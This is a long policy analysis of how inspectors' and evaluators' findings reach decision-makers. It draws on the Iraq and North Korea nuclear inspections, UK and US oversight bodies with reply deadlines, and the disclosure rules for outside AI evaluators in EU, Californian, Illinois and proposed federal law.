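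On February 14, Blix said cooperation had improved and questioned some of the satellite evidence that the United States had shown the Council nine days earlier. ElBaradei still had no proof of illegal nuclear activity. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports that he planned to bring in more inspectors, analysts and translators.

The report that most damaged the case for war came on March 7. Britain and the United States had publicly accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium in Africa, and the IAEA had examined documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger. Inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, according to VOA. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reported that ElBaradei told the Council the documents were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them "unfounded". Outside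 experts had agreed with the IAEA's findings.

The Independent reported that ElBaradei had also "confirmed" that the aluminium tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges. Blix's book *Disarming Iraq* is more cautious, describing the tubes as "not likely" to have been related to centrifuges. Thirteen days before the invasion began, Blix told the Council that Iraq's destruction of its Al Samoud 2 missiles was "a substantial measure of disarmament" and that the remaining work would take months.

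The inspectors might have exposed the forgery sooner if they had received the documents earlier. The US State Department had made the uranium claim in a fact sheet on December 19, but a US Senate inquiry later found that the government did not give the IAEA copies of the documents until early February. The agency then needed about a month to show they were fakes. Because of this delay at the access stage, the finding came when troops were already in place.

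### How governments used the inspectors' reports

The American and British governments quoted the inspectors selectively. President George W. Bush repeated the claim about the tubes in his State of the Union address on January 28, the day after ElBaradei cast doubt on it. On February 5 his secretary of state, Colin Powell, quoted Blix's criticism of Iraq to the Council. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, cited the inspectors' list of unanswered questions when he asked Parliament to approve the war. The quotations were accurate, and anyone could check them against the full reports.

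On March 16 Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of underestimating Iraq. The second claim had some basis, since the agency had failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, as Time's *Bomb Brigades* recalled. A fruitless search should be more reassuring when the searchers are better at finding what they are looking for. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a programme exists. Finding nothing should lower that confidence to about 82% if inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting an existing programme, and to about 47% if they had a 90% chance.

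But this argument doesn't apply to the Niger documents. The inspectors had shown that a piece of the governments' own evidence was forged, which should have made officials less sure of their starting figure, even if the inspectors were bad at searching.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without having to negotiate for access. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Blix had told the Council that he couldn't account for Iraq's banned weapons, which accurately described the evidence, and had never said that Iraq was free of them.

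Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented its assessments of Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty, and that in March 2003 war was not yet a last resort. It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. They can hardly have considered the inspectors' findings on their merits without examining that possibility, so the findings were lost at the response stage.

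The inspectors' reports may still have had an effect. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for war, because they could not get enough votes, and most Council members wanted the inspections to continue. Many of those members also faced hostile public opinion at home, and France had threatened a veto, so nobody can say how many votes the inspectors changed. The war went ahead without the resolution. Because the reports were public, Chilcot and anyone else could also compare what ministers had said with what the inspectors had told them.

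Publication did not solve the problem in this case. The inspectors controlled their own reports, had direct access to the decision-makers and spoke on television. A better-designed report would have made little difference to a government that had already chosen its policy.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

Ten years earlier, when Blix headed the IAEA, the agency found a discrepancy in North Korea and brought it to the Security Council in less than a year. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its safeguards agreement, which gave inspectors access to its nuclear material, came into force on April 10, 1992. On May 4, North Korea declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

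Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from making it. By July the results no longer fitted the declaration. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, the declared plutonium pointed to waste that the inspectors had not seen, and together they suggested several operations instead of one. Blix told the Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match, so two more gloves must exist somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

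The agency first tried to settle the matter quietly. In September two officials visited a building they thought might hold waste, but saw only one storey, containing military equipment. Satellite images later showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, and a second site that had been covered with earth and planted with trees. The United States supplied the images, according to the UN. Waste is harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

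North Korea refused further visits on the grounds that the sites were military. The dates in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) show how the dispute then moved upwards:

| Date in 1993 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Blix formally requests a special inspection of both sites |
| February 25 | The IAEA's Board of Governors calls access "essential and urgent" and asks for a report within a month |
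| March 12 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty |
| March 18 | The Board confirms that the safeguards agreement still applies |
| March 31 | Blix reports that North Korea is still refusing access |
| April 1 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers it to the Security Council |
| May 11 | The Council adopts resolution 825, which calls on North Korea to comply |

The referral took 51 days from the formal request, and the Council's resolution another 40. The IAEA's statute limited everyone's freedom to withhold the finding along the way. Inspectors "shall report" non-compliance to the director general, who "shall thereupon transmit" it to the Board, and the Board must report any non-compliance it finds to all members and to the United Nations. But the Board first has to decide that non-compliance exists, and a more timid Board could have avoided deciding. The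 IAEA also had a strong motive to be firm after its embarrassment over Iraq, so the rules don't fully explain the referral.

Two other features helped. The safeguards agreement allowed the Board to report that the agency was unable to verify North Korea's declaration, so the country's refusal of access became part of the finding and could not stop it. Apollo Research has a similar right to report that OpenAI has declined to confirm something, though AI evaluators have no equivalent of the Security Council to report to. The Board also met in closed session to see the satellite pictures and detailed measurements, so the confidential evidence reached the people who had to decide. Byrne later asked Anthropic to allow roughly the same thing.

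The rules got the finding to the Council but could not force North Korea to open the buildings. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. In 2002 the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

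### Hindsight and the warnings that nobody remembers

All four cases look clearer now than they did at the time. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the Rogers Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Members of an inquiry always know the outcome, and knowing an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events. Those who had been told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

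The managers had seen more reassuring evidence. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants without destroying a reactor. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying with the faulty joint in ordinary weather. The plutonium discrepancy might also have been innocent. Blix told the Council that errors in such declarations are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. His officials had inspected one suspicious site in September 1992 and removed it from the list.

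Selection is a bigger problem than hindsight. Investigators searched the files of Thiokol and Babcock & Wilcox because serious accidents had happened. They would probably find alarming memos at many companies whose products never failed. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 risky decisions, someone objects in writing to 200 of them, and ten end in disaster, all among those 200. Every inquiry into a disaster will then find an ignored warning, even though no disaster followed 190 of the 200 warnings, or 95%.

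Managers still shouldn't ignore such warnings. If heeding a warning always prevents the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the disaster would do more than 20 times as much harm as heeding the warning. Delaying the Challenger launch until a warmer day would easily have met that test. Shutting down every reactor of one design over a memo might not have, but sending the operators a page of new instructions would have. This calculation depends most on the share of warnings that turn out to be right, which can't be estimated from the disaster cases.

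Warnings that were heeded are just as hard to count. The day before the Challenger accident, NASA called off the launch because of crosswinds. That decision may or may not have prevented a crash, and no commission investigated it.

Before the invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies warned that the country possessed banned weapons. Their governments acted on the warning, which was false, and dismissed the inspectors' more reassuring finding, believing that this was the careful choice. A reader who learned from Challenger that leaders should always listen to people raising the alarm would have supported the invasion.

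A fairer test would be to follow every safety objection that an organisation recorded in a given year, before anyone knew the outcome, and see who received it, what they did and whether it proved right. That requires records from uneventful years as well as bad ones. Inspectorates that must publish every report, whatever the findings, come closer to having them.

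## Inspectorates with fixed rules for publication and reply

Some public inspectorates work under rules that set who publishes a report and how soon the recipient must answer it. A compulsory reply is a legal or formal duty to answer a finding, usually by a deadline, and without that duty a minister can read a report and not respond.

This section compares three British systems and two American ones. The prisons inspectorate for England and Wales can send the justice secretary an Urgent Notification about a prison in serious trouble. Coroners, who investigate sudden or unexplained deaths, write Prevention of Future Deaths reports when they see a risk that other people will die. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines the immigration and customs work of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and sends reports to the home secretary. In the United States, the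 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, and inspectors general audit federal agencies from inside.

| System | Who may trigger a report | Who controls publication | Deadline for a reply | What happens if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent Notification | The chief inspector of prisons, after an inspection | The chief inspector | 28 days, in public | No penalty, but anyone can see that the reply is late |
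| Prevention of Future Deaths report | A coroner, who must report a risk of future deaths | The Chief Coroner, who normally publishes | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it | The Chief Coroner may name the recipient; no penalty |
| NTSB recommendation | The Board | The Board | 90 days for the transportation secretary; 30 if urgent, under the department's own policy | The recommendation stays listed as awaiting a response |
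| US inspector general's report | The inspector general | The agency head must pass reports to Congress | Seven days to forward a report of a serious problem; 12 months to finish acting on a recommendation | The inspector general lists unfinished action in each half-yearly report |
| Borders inspector's report | The chief inspector | The home secretary | No binding deadline in 2024 | The report could stay unpublished |

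### Prison inspectors and the 28-day reply

Ministers have no legal duty to answer an Urgent Notification, but they have done so reliably. The government and the inspectorate agreed the procedure in 2017, after a bill that would have made it law fell at that year's election. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons welcomes new urgent notification agreement* (2017) records that the justice secretary accepted public accountability for the response on behalf of current and future holders of the office. The current rules are in a Ministry of Justice framework document (2025), which states that it confers no legal powers or responsibilities.

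The chief inspector decides whether a prison needs a notification after considering factors such as repeated poor scores, a failure to act on earlier concerns and the prison's capacity to improve. The notification letter must reach the justice secretary within seven days of the end of the inspection. The inspectorate publishes it 24 hours later and sends it to the media. The justice secretary then has 28 days to explain publicly how conditions will improve, so a plan should be public about five weeks after the inspectors leave. Nobody outside the inspectorate clears its reports, though the prison may see a draft to correct factual errors.

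HM Inspectorate of Prisons issued four notifications in the year to March 2026, and its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) says the justice secretary answered all four within 28 days with an action plan. Ministers seem to work to the 28-day deadline and use all the time it allows. The ministry's pages *Urgent notification for Rainsbrook Secure Training Centre* (2020), *Urgent notification for HMP Manchester* (2024) and *Second Urgent Notification for HMP Woodhill* (2026) show that all three replies appeared on day 28.

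A prompt reply did not fix the problems at Woodhill, a high-security prison in the south of England. The prison had already received a notification at its previous inspection, and in 2026 inspectors found that it had deteriorated since 2023 despite substantial support. In the reply, *Urgent Notification* (Lammy, 2026), the justice secretary called the second consecutive notification disappointing, acknowledged that safety outcomes had been persistently poor since 2018, and promised more support.

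Ordinary inspection reports have sometimes achieved even less. At Swaleside, another prison that received a notification in 2025, managers had not fully addressed any of the concerns from the 2023 inspection. At Nottingham, the first prison to receive a notification, managers had carried out only 12 of 48 earlier recommendations, according to Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice. The inspectorate says it cannot enforce its findings, but it carries out 15 to 20 progress reviews a year, usually eight to 12 months after an inspection, and publishes the results.

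### Coroners' reports and missing replies

Recipients of coroners' reports must by law reply, but many replies are late or missing. A recipient has 56 days to say what action it has taken or will take, and when, or to explain why it proposes none. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, the Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply. Recipients can ask for redactions, but only the Chief Coroner can make them. If a document can't be published safely or would make no sense after redaction, it is replaced by a short notice that readers can request a copy from the local coroner. Readers therefore know that a report exists, and in Dye's model that knowledge makes silence informative.

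Coroners cannot punish a poor or missing reply to a prevention of future deaths report (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report*, 2022). Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Chief coroner's new 'badge of dishonour' for failing organisations* repeats an estimate that only 47.8% of these reports since July 2013 have a full published reply. In *Deaths in the NHS*, Richards (2024) found that the share for ambulance services ranged from 35% in London to 67% in Yorkshire and on the south-east coast.

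Response rates are lower for some groups. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of coroners' reports on blood-thinning drugs, found replies to 60 of the 118 reports sent to health service bodies (51%), five of the 17 sent to government bodies (29%) and four of the 21 sent to professional bodies (19%). Health service bodies replied on time to only 38% of the reports they received.

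An organisation can reply without addressing the concerns raised. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, a review of research, summarises a 2023 study by David Baker and colleagues of 210 replies about deaths linked to mental health. Organisations often wrote generic letters that ignored the coroner's concerns, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed somebody else.

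### Naming those who don't reply

In January 2025 the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, began a policy of publicly naming recipients that fail to reply. She called a place on the list a "badge of dishonour", according to *Prevention of Future Death Reports* (Prager and Smith, 2025). Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) counted 46 organisations on the first list, including universities, police forces and hospital trusts. The law firm knew of at least one that was listed even though it had replied.

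The Chief Coroner's office removes a name from its list of non-responders once the reply arrives. By summer 2026, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) still listed 25 reports with replies due between January and mid-December 2024. For the next three half-years it listed 12, nine and three. The first period is almost twice as long as each of the others, so the rate was about the same in the first two periods and fell after that. The older lists have also had more time to shrink, which suggests that the true fall was steeper.

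The lists are probably incomplete, so naming may have worked less well than they suggest. Prager and Smith note that coroners issued 550 reports in 2023. If 47.8% of those had a full published reply, about 290 did not, which is far more than the 25 reports still listed for 2024 or the 46 organisations first named. Some of the missing replies may have reached the coroner but not the website. Some unanswered reports may be missing from the lists, because the Chief Coroner's office includes a case only after the local coroner's office confirms that no reply has come. Coroners might also have granted more extensions as the lists became known.

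The Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* already named organisations that had missed the 56-day deadline as of May 2012, under an earlier version of the rule. Naming them didn't end the problem, and the effect of the new lists could also fade.

The ministry that published the 2012 list was named in connection with seven of the 25 reports still outstanding from 2024, but it answered all four Urgent Notifications in 2025–26 on time. Only the coroners' reports impose a legal duty, so legal force can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that an Urgent Notification is rare, goes to one named minister and appears in the press a day later, so everybody knows when the answer is due. A coroner's report is one of hundreds. InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unsigned website that counts published replies, lists 166 reports to the ministry's prison and probation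 service, with 22% of them overdue. The figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the service treats coroners' reports as routine correspondence.

### The NTSB's recommendations

American law is more specific about what a reply must contain. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations*, the transportation secretary must send a formal written reply to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the secretary may adopt the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse, and must propose a timetable for adoption or give reasons for refusal. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) adds a 30-day deadline for urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to send the NTSB regular written updates on every open recommendation.

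The Board then grades the reply. PHMSA, which regulates pipelines and hazardous materials, lists the grades in *Aviation Recommendations*. They include "Open Acceptable Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response". A recommendation stays open even after the agency has promised action the Board finds acceptable, so a reader can see that the agency has agreed but has not finished the work.

Congress also hears from both the secretary and the Board. The secretary must submit a separate report on the state of the recommendations, and if it does not arrive, the Board tells the responsible committees, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. If it does arrive, the Board has 90 days to send comments to the secretary and the committees, so it can correct a report that overstates progress.

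The NTSB can keep arguing for its recommendations in public. In 2026 it published a table comparing two bills in Congress with its recommendation that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of nearby aircraft. According to the table, one bill required the equipment in every type of airspace the Board had listed, while the other, subject to a further analysis, did not require it in any. Legislators could see on one page how far each bill departed from the Board's advice.

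### Accepted recommendations and finished work

It is easy to promise action, so an acceptance rate can greatly overstate what changes. The clearest figures come from the Australian state of Victoria. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had three months to answer a coroner's recommendation, and the coroners' court publishes the answers online. The bodies do not have to follow the recommendations.

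Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety*, asked organisations directly what they had done, on average 13 months after the recommendation, rather than relying on their written answers, which can be vague. Of 164 recommendations, the organisations said they had accepted and implemented 60 (37%), rejected 45 (27%), and carried out the other 59 (36%) without being prompted by the recommendation, often after an internal investigation.

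The 37% is generous because in nine of the 60 cases the organisation had decided to act but was still considering how. Without those, the share is 31%. But both figures unfairly count work that was already done as a failure to respond. Organisations accepted 57% of the 105 recommendations that still needed action.

The high share of work already done partly reflects slow reporting. Recommendations came an average of almost three years after the death, and a deadline for the reply can't make up for that. With a similar delay in AI, an evaluator would be advising a company about a model it had replaced long before.

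The reasons organisations gave for their decisions are fairly encouraging, because they suggest that publicity helps. For the 60 recommendations they accepted, organisations rated knowing that a reply was mandatory and would appear online as an important reason in 31 cases, their reputation in 37, and preventing future harm in 56. They most often rejected recommendations as impractical or irrelevant to their work. Some of those objections were probably correct, since coroners are not experts in every organisation they write to.

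But there is no sign that the compulsory reply raised acceptance. A 2008 study by Ray Watterson and colleagues, published before the duty began, found that organisations in Victoria accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part. Sutherland and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. The later survey also covered only organisations that had sent the coroner a reply, and 59% of those it approached took part. People who had ignored a recommendation may have been less willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

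Nobody could calculate an equivalent acceptance rate for England and Wales from the reports alone. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* points out that coroners there report concerns and do not make recommendations. A hospital can reply that it has reviewed its procedures, and there may be no specific action to check. The prison inspectors, through return visits, and the NTSB, through its open cases, at least distinguish between promised actions and completed ones.

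### US inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. They audit and investigate the agencies in which they work, and the U.S. Code requires each to prepare a report by April 30 and October 31 every year. The agency head passes these reports to Congress. Another provision gives the agency 12 months from an inspector general's report to carry out its managers' decision on each recommendation. If the agency misses that deadline, the inspector general must mention the unfinished work in every half-yearly report until it is complete.

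Inspectors general have a faster route, the seven-day letter, for "particularly serious or flagrant problems". According to the text on OpenJurist, the inspector general reports the problem immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days. The person with the most reason to hide the problem therefore has to report it to Congress. The agency has a week to start fixing the problem, but little time to negotiate over the report's wording.

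By law, an agency head may not stop an inspector general from starting or completing an audit (FedLexGraph, *Inspectors General*). The president can remove an inspector general but must send both houses of Congress the reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump removed 17 inspectors general without the required notice to Congress. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the stated reason was unspecified "changing priorities". Eight of them sued in February, seeking reinstatement and back pay. Government lawyers replied that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. They argued that the duty to notify Congress was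 in a separate sentence of the law and did not limit the power of removal.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted by Mike Spector of Reuters. But she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that they had to show irreparable harm, and she did not think that losing 30 days of work qualified. If she reinstated them, the president could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again. She also questioned whether Congress could limit this presidential power and, as PYMNTS reported, put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the removal of a Federal Trade Commission leader.

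The deadlines and reporting duties remained in law after the removals, but they don't protect inspectors general from dismissal. A successor who writes a blunt report, such as a seven-day letter, now takes a greater risk, because the president can dismiss an inspector general without notice and a court may find the dismissal illegal without reversing it.

### The dismissal of David Neal

David Neal became the UK's borders inspector in March 2021. The Home Office sponsored his office, which reported on the department's work, and his reports became public only when the home secretary published them. According to The Independent, 15 reports were unpublished by February 2024, the oldest dating from April 2023.

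That month Neal told the Daily Mail that hundreds of high-risk flights had landed in the UK without checks by border officers. The Home Office denied the claim, accused him of putting "misleading data into the public domain", and dismissed him within two days of the interview. According to Civil Service World, the department said he had "breached the terms of appointment and lost the confidence of the home secretary", and Neal said he had released the information because there was a strong public interest in it and the Home Office was not publishing his reports. HuffPost UK's *'Total Tory Chaos'* reports that the department was already recruiting his successor.

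The two explanations are compatible. An inspector who gives a newspaper figures the department disputes may well breach the terms of the job, and the department is entitled to object if the figures are wrong. The backlog was a separate matter, which the home secretary, James Cleverly, did not deny. He told Parliament the department was "committed to publishing the reports", but The Sunday Post noted that he set no deadline.

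The Home Office then released 12 of them on a single afternoon before the end of the month. EIN, an immigration law information service, listed the batch, which included an inspection, finished in April 2023, of Afghan resettlement schemes. Two more reports, on visas for care workers and on border checks at London's City Airport, followed in March, according to EIN's *David Neal details ‘shocking’ findings over care visas and border security*. The Home Office released most of the backlog within days of a public row, so it probably had not needed the preceding months to prepare it.

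Rutter (2024), in *David Neal's sacking shows why independent inspectors need more powers*, argues that inspectors need the right to publish independently of those they inspect. The example of the prisons inspectorate supports this. It too gets most of its money from the ministry whose work it inspects, and a ministry official appraises its performance every year. But the chief inspector of prisons chooses when to publish, so ministers cannot hold back reports they dislike. Without that right, Neal could only wait or go to the press. The right to publish would not have stopped the home secretary from dismissing him, but it would have removed one of Neal's two reasons for giving the interview.

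### What the compulsory reply adds

A compulsory reply seems to work best when the report is already public and one senior person has to answer it. If the home secretary had been required to reply to Neal within 28 days of publication, the deadline would never have started for the unpublished reports. To cover unpublished reports, the deadline would have to run from the day the home secretary received them.

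The comparison can't prove that the duty to reply has any effect, because the five systems differ in too many other ways. They deal with different dangers and issue between four and several hundred reports a year, and the recipients have different budgets and political worries. A government may also accept a strict deadline only where it already intends to act.

Following the same institution over time is not much more reliable. If every prison had a 10% chance of a disastrous inspection each time, purely through bad luck, 90% of those that received an Urgent Notification would avoid one at the next inspection, even if the minister's reply had been worthless. Woodhill's second failure doesn't show that the procedure is useless, since the prison might have got even worse without the extra support.

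Coroners could provide better evidence, because they write enough reports for a randomised test. The Chief Coroner could choose some reports at random and either address them to a named executive or publicly announce at the start when the reply is due. The replies, and what the organisations had done a year later, could then be compared with those for the remaining reports. The organisations' actions matter more, because an organisation under pressure to reply can send a generic letter on time.

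What a reply must contain also matters. Anthropic gave the House of Commons committee a single reason for all of its redactions, and no rule prevented this. A rule like the NTSB's would have required reasons for each redaction, and the committee could have seen which ones the company found hardest to defend.

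## What the law requires AI developers to disclose

When a large AI developer redacts a document that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule did not apply to METR's November report on Anthropic because the report was not one of those documents.

Most of the rules now in force cover what developers write about themselves, and an outside evaluator's findings reach readers mainly through the developer's summary.

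### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

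The Act does not require outside testers, and NPR describes their use as a recommendation. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or unless they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Because few evaluators are available, developers may be able to use the second exception often.

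A signatory chooses its own evaluators. The signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact that report only where national security law requires it. The Model Report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract between developer and evaluator could keep a finding from the AI Office. The public receives only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

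The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in which case the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### California and New York

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and imposes most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

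The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't request these summaries, but officials could learn something from them about internal models that outsiders rarely see.

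New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the requirements in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. OpenAI has endorsed the shared requirements as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

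### Saying that outsiders took part

Requiring developers to say that outsiders took part is much weaker than making them publish what the outsiders found. Illinois uses the same wording as California, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a provision that lets developers put the information in a system card. A developer could apparently satisfy this part of the duty by writing that SecureBio had tested a model's biology abilities for four days, without giving the result.

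The developer must also summarise the results of its own risk assessments. If the outsider carried out one of those assessments, the summary should cover it. But the developer's framework largely determines which tests count, and the developer writes the summary.

Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice before California's SB 53 existed. A developer in the same position could state in its transparency report that Apollo had tested an early version, summarise its own favourable tests of the finished model, and leave out the advice. The omission might break the state's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general could hardly act on it without first learning of the advice.

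Even the weaker duty has some value. If a transparency report names the evaluator and the test, readers learn that a result exists, as they would from a public register of evaluations, and journalists can ask what the evaluator found. They have much less to ask about if the developer writes only "External experts contributed to our assessment."

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Besides requiring disclosure, the law provides confidential channels for employees who report dangers. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier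 AI* (2026).

The audits begin on January 1, 2028. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and also sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This would make an outside auditor's report public, which neither California nor New York requires.

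Cooley (2026) says the law shifts companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. The audit has a narrower purpose, which according to Carahsoft is to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without judging whether the model was dangerous.

Auditors can check less when a framework is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. If a framework says only that the company may consider a pause, the company complies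 whether or not it pauses, so careful drafting can help it pass an audit as much as careful testing can.

Fines may be too small to change this. According to Carahsoft, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company required to have an audit, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

### California's verifiers and auditors

California passed two laws about outside evaluators in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up, by January 1, 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence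 Safety Risks*.

An IVO can accept the market rate from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. Every year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report its findings. An earlier draft would have required it to report whether existing safeguards were adequate to reduce the risks, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

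A still earlier draft would have given developers a reason to seek certification. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but not conclusive. A developer that expects a favourable audit may still want one, but a developer with doubts has a reason to avoid creating a document that a plaintiff could use.

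The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about how auditors work. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An ordinary test of what a model can do would probably not count as such an audit. Auditors can't assess their own work, seek a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone to it who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law does not.

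Under AB 1405, the auditor must explain in its report the evidence for the results, suggest fixes where appropriate, and say which matters within the audit's scope it could not assess and where it lacked access. SecureBio voluntarily disclosed that it had less time than agreed, and a rule like this would have required it to do so. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, which already knows what access it refused. Neither the agency nor the public automatically receives a copy, and the company does not have to say whether it will make the suggested fixes.

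### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Daniel King, who supports the bill, writes that it would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess whether a developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it.

According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, the audits would be annual, with a summary and a redacted report made public within 30 days. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that developers would also publish transparency reports, which they could redact to protect trade secrets or security. They would report critical safety incidents to a federal Under Secretary, and large developers would also report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.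 State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a finding that one authority ignored might reach another. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The federal audits would be more thorough than those in Illinois but would cover fewer companies. They would apply only to "very large" developers, and PolicyRisk gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A company with $1 billion in revenue would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The difference matters because the bill would also replace the state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

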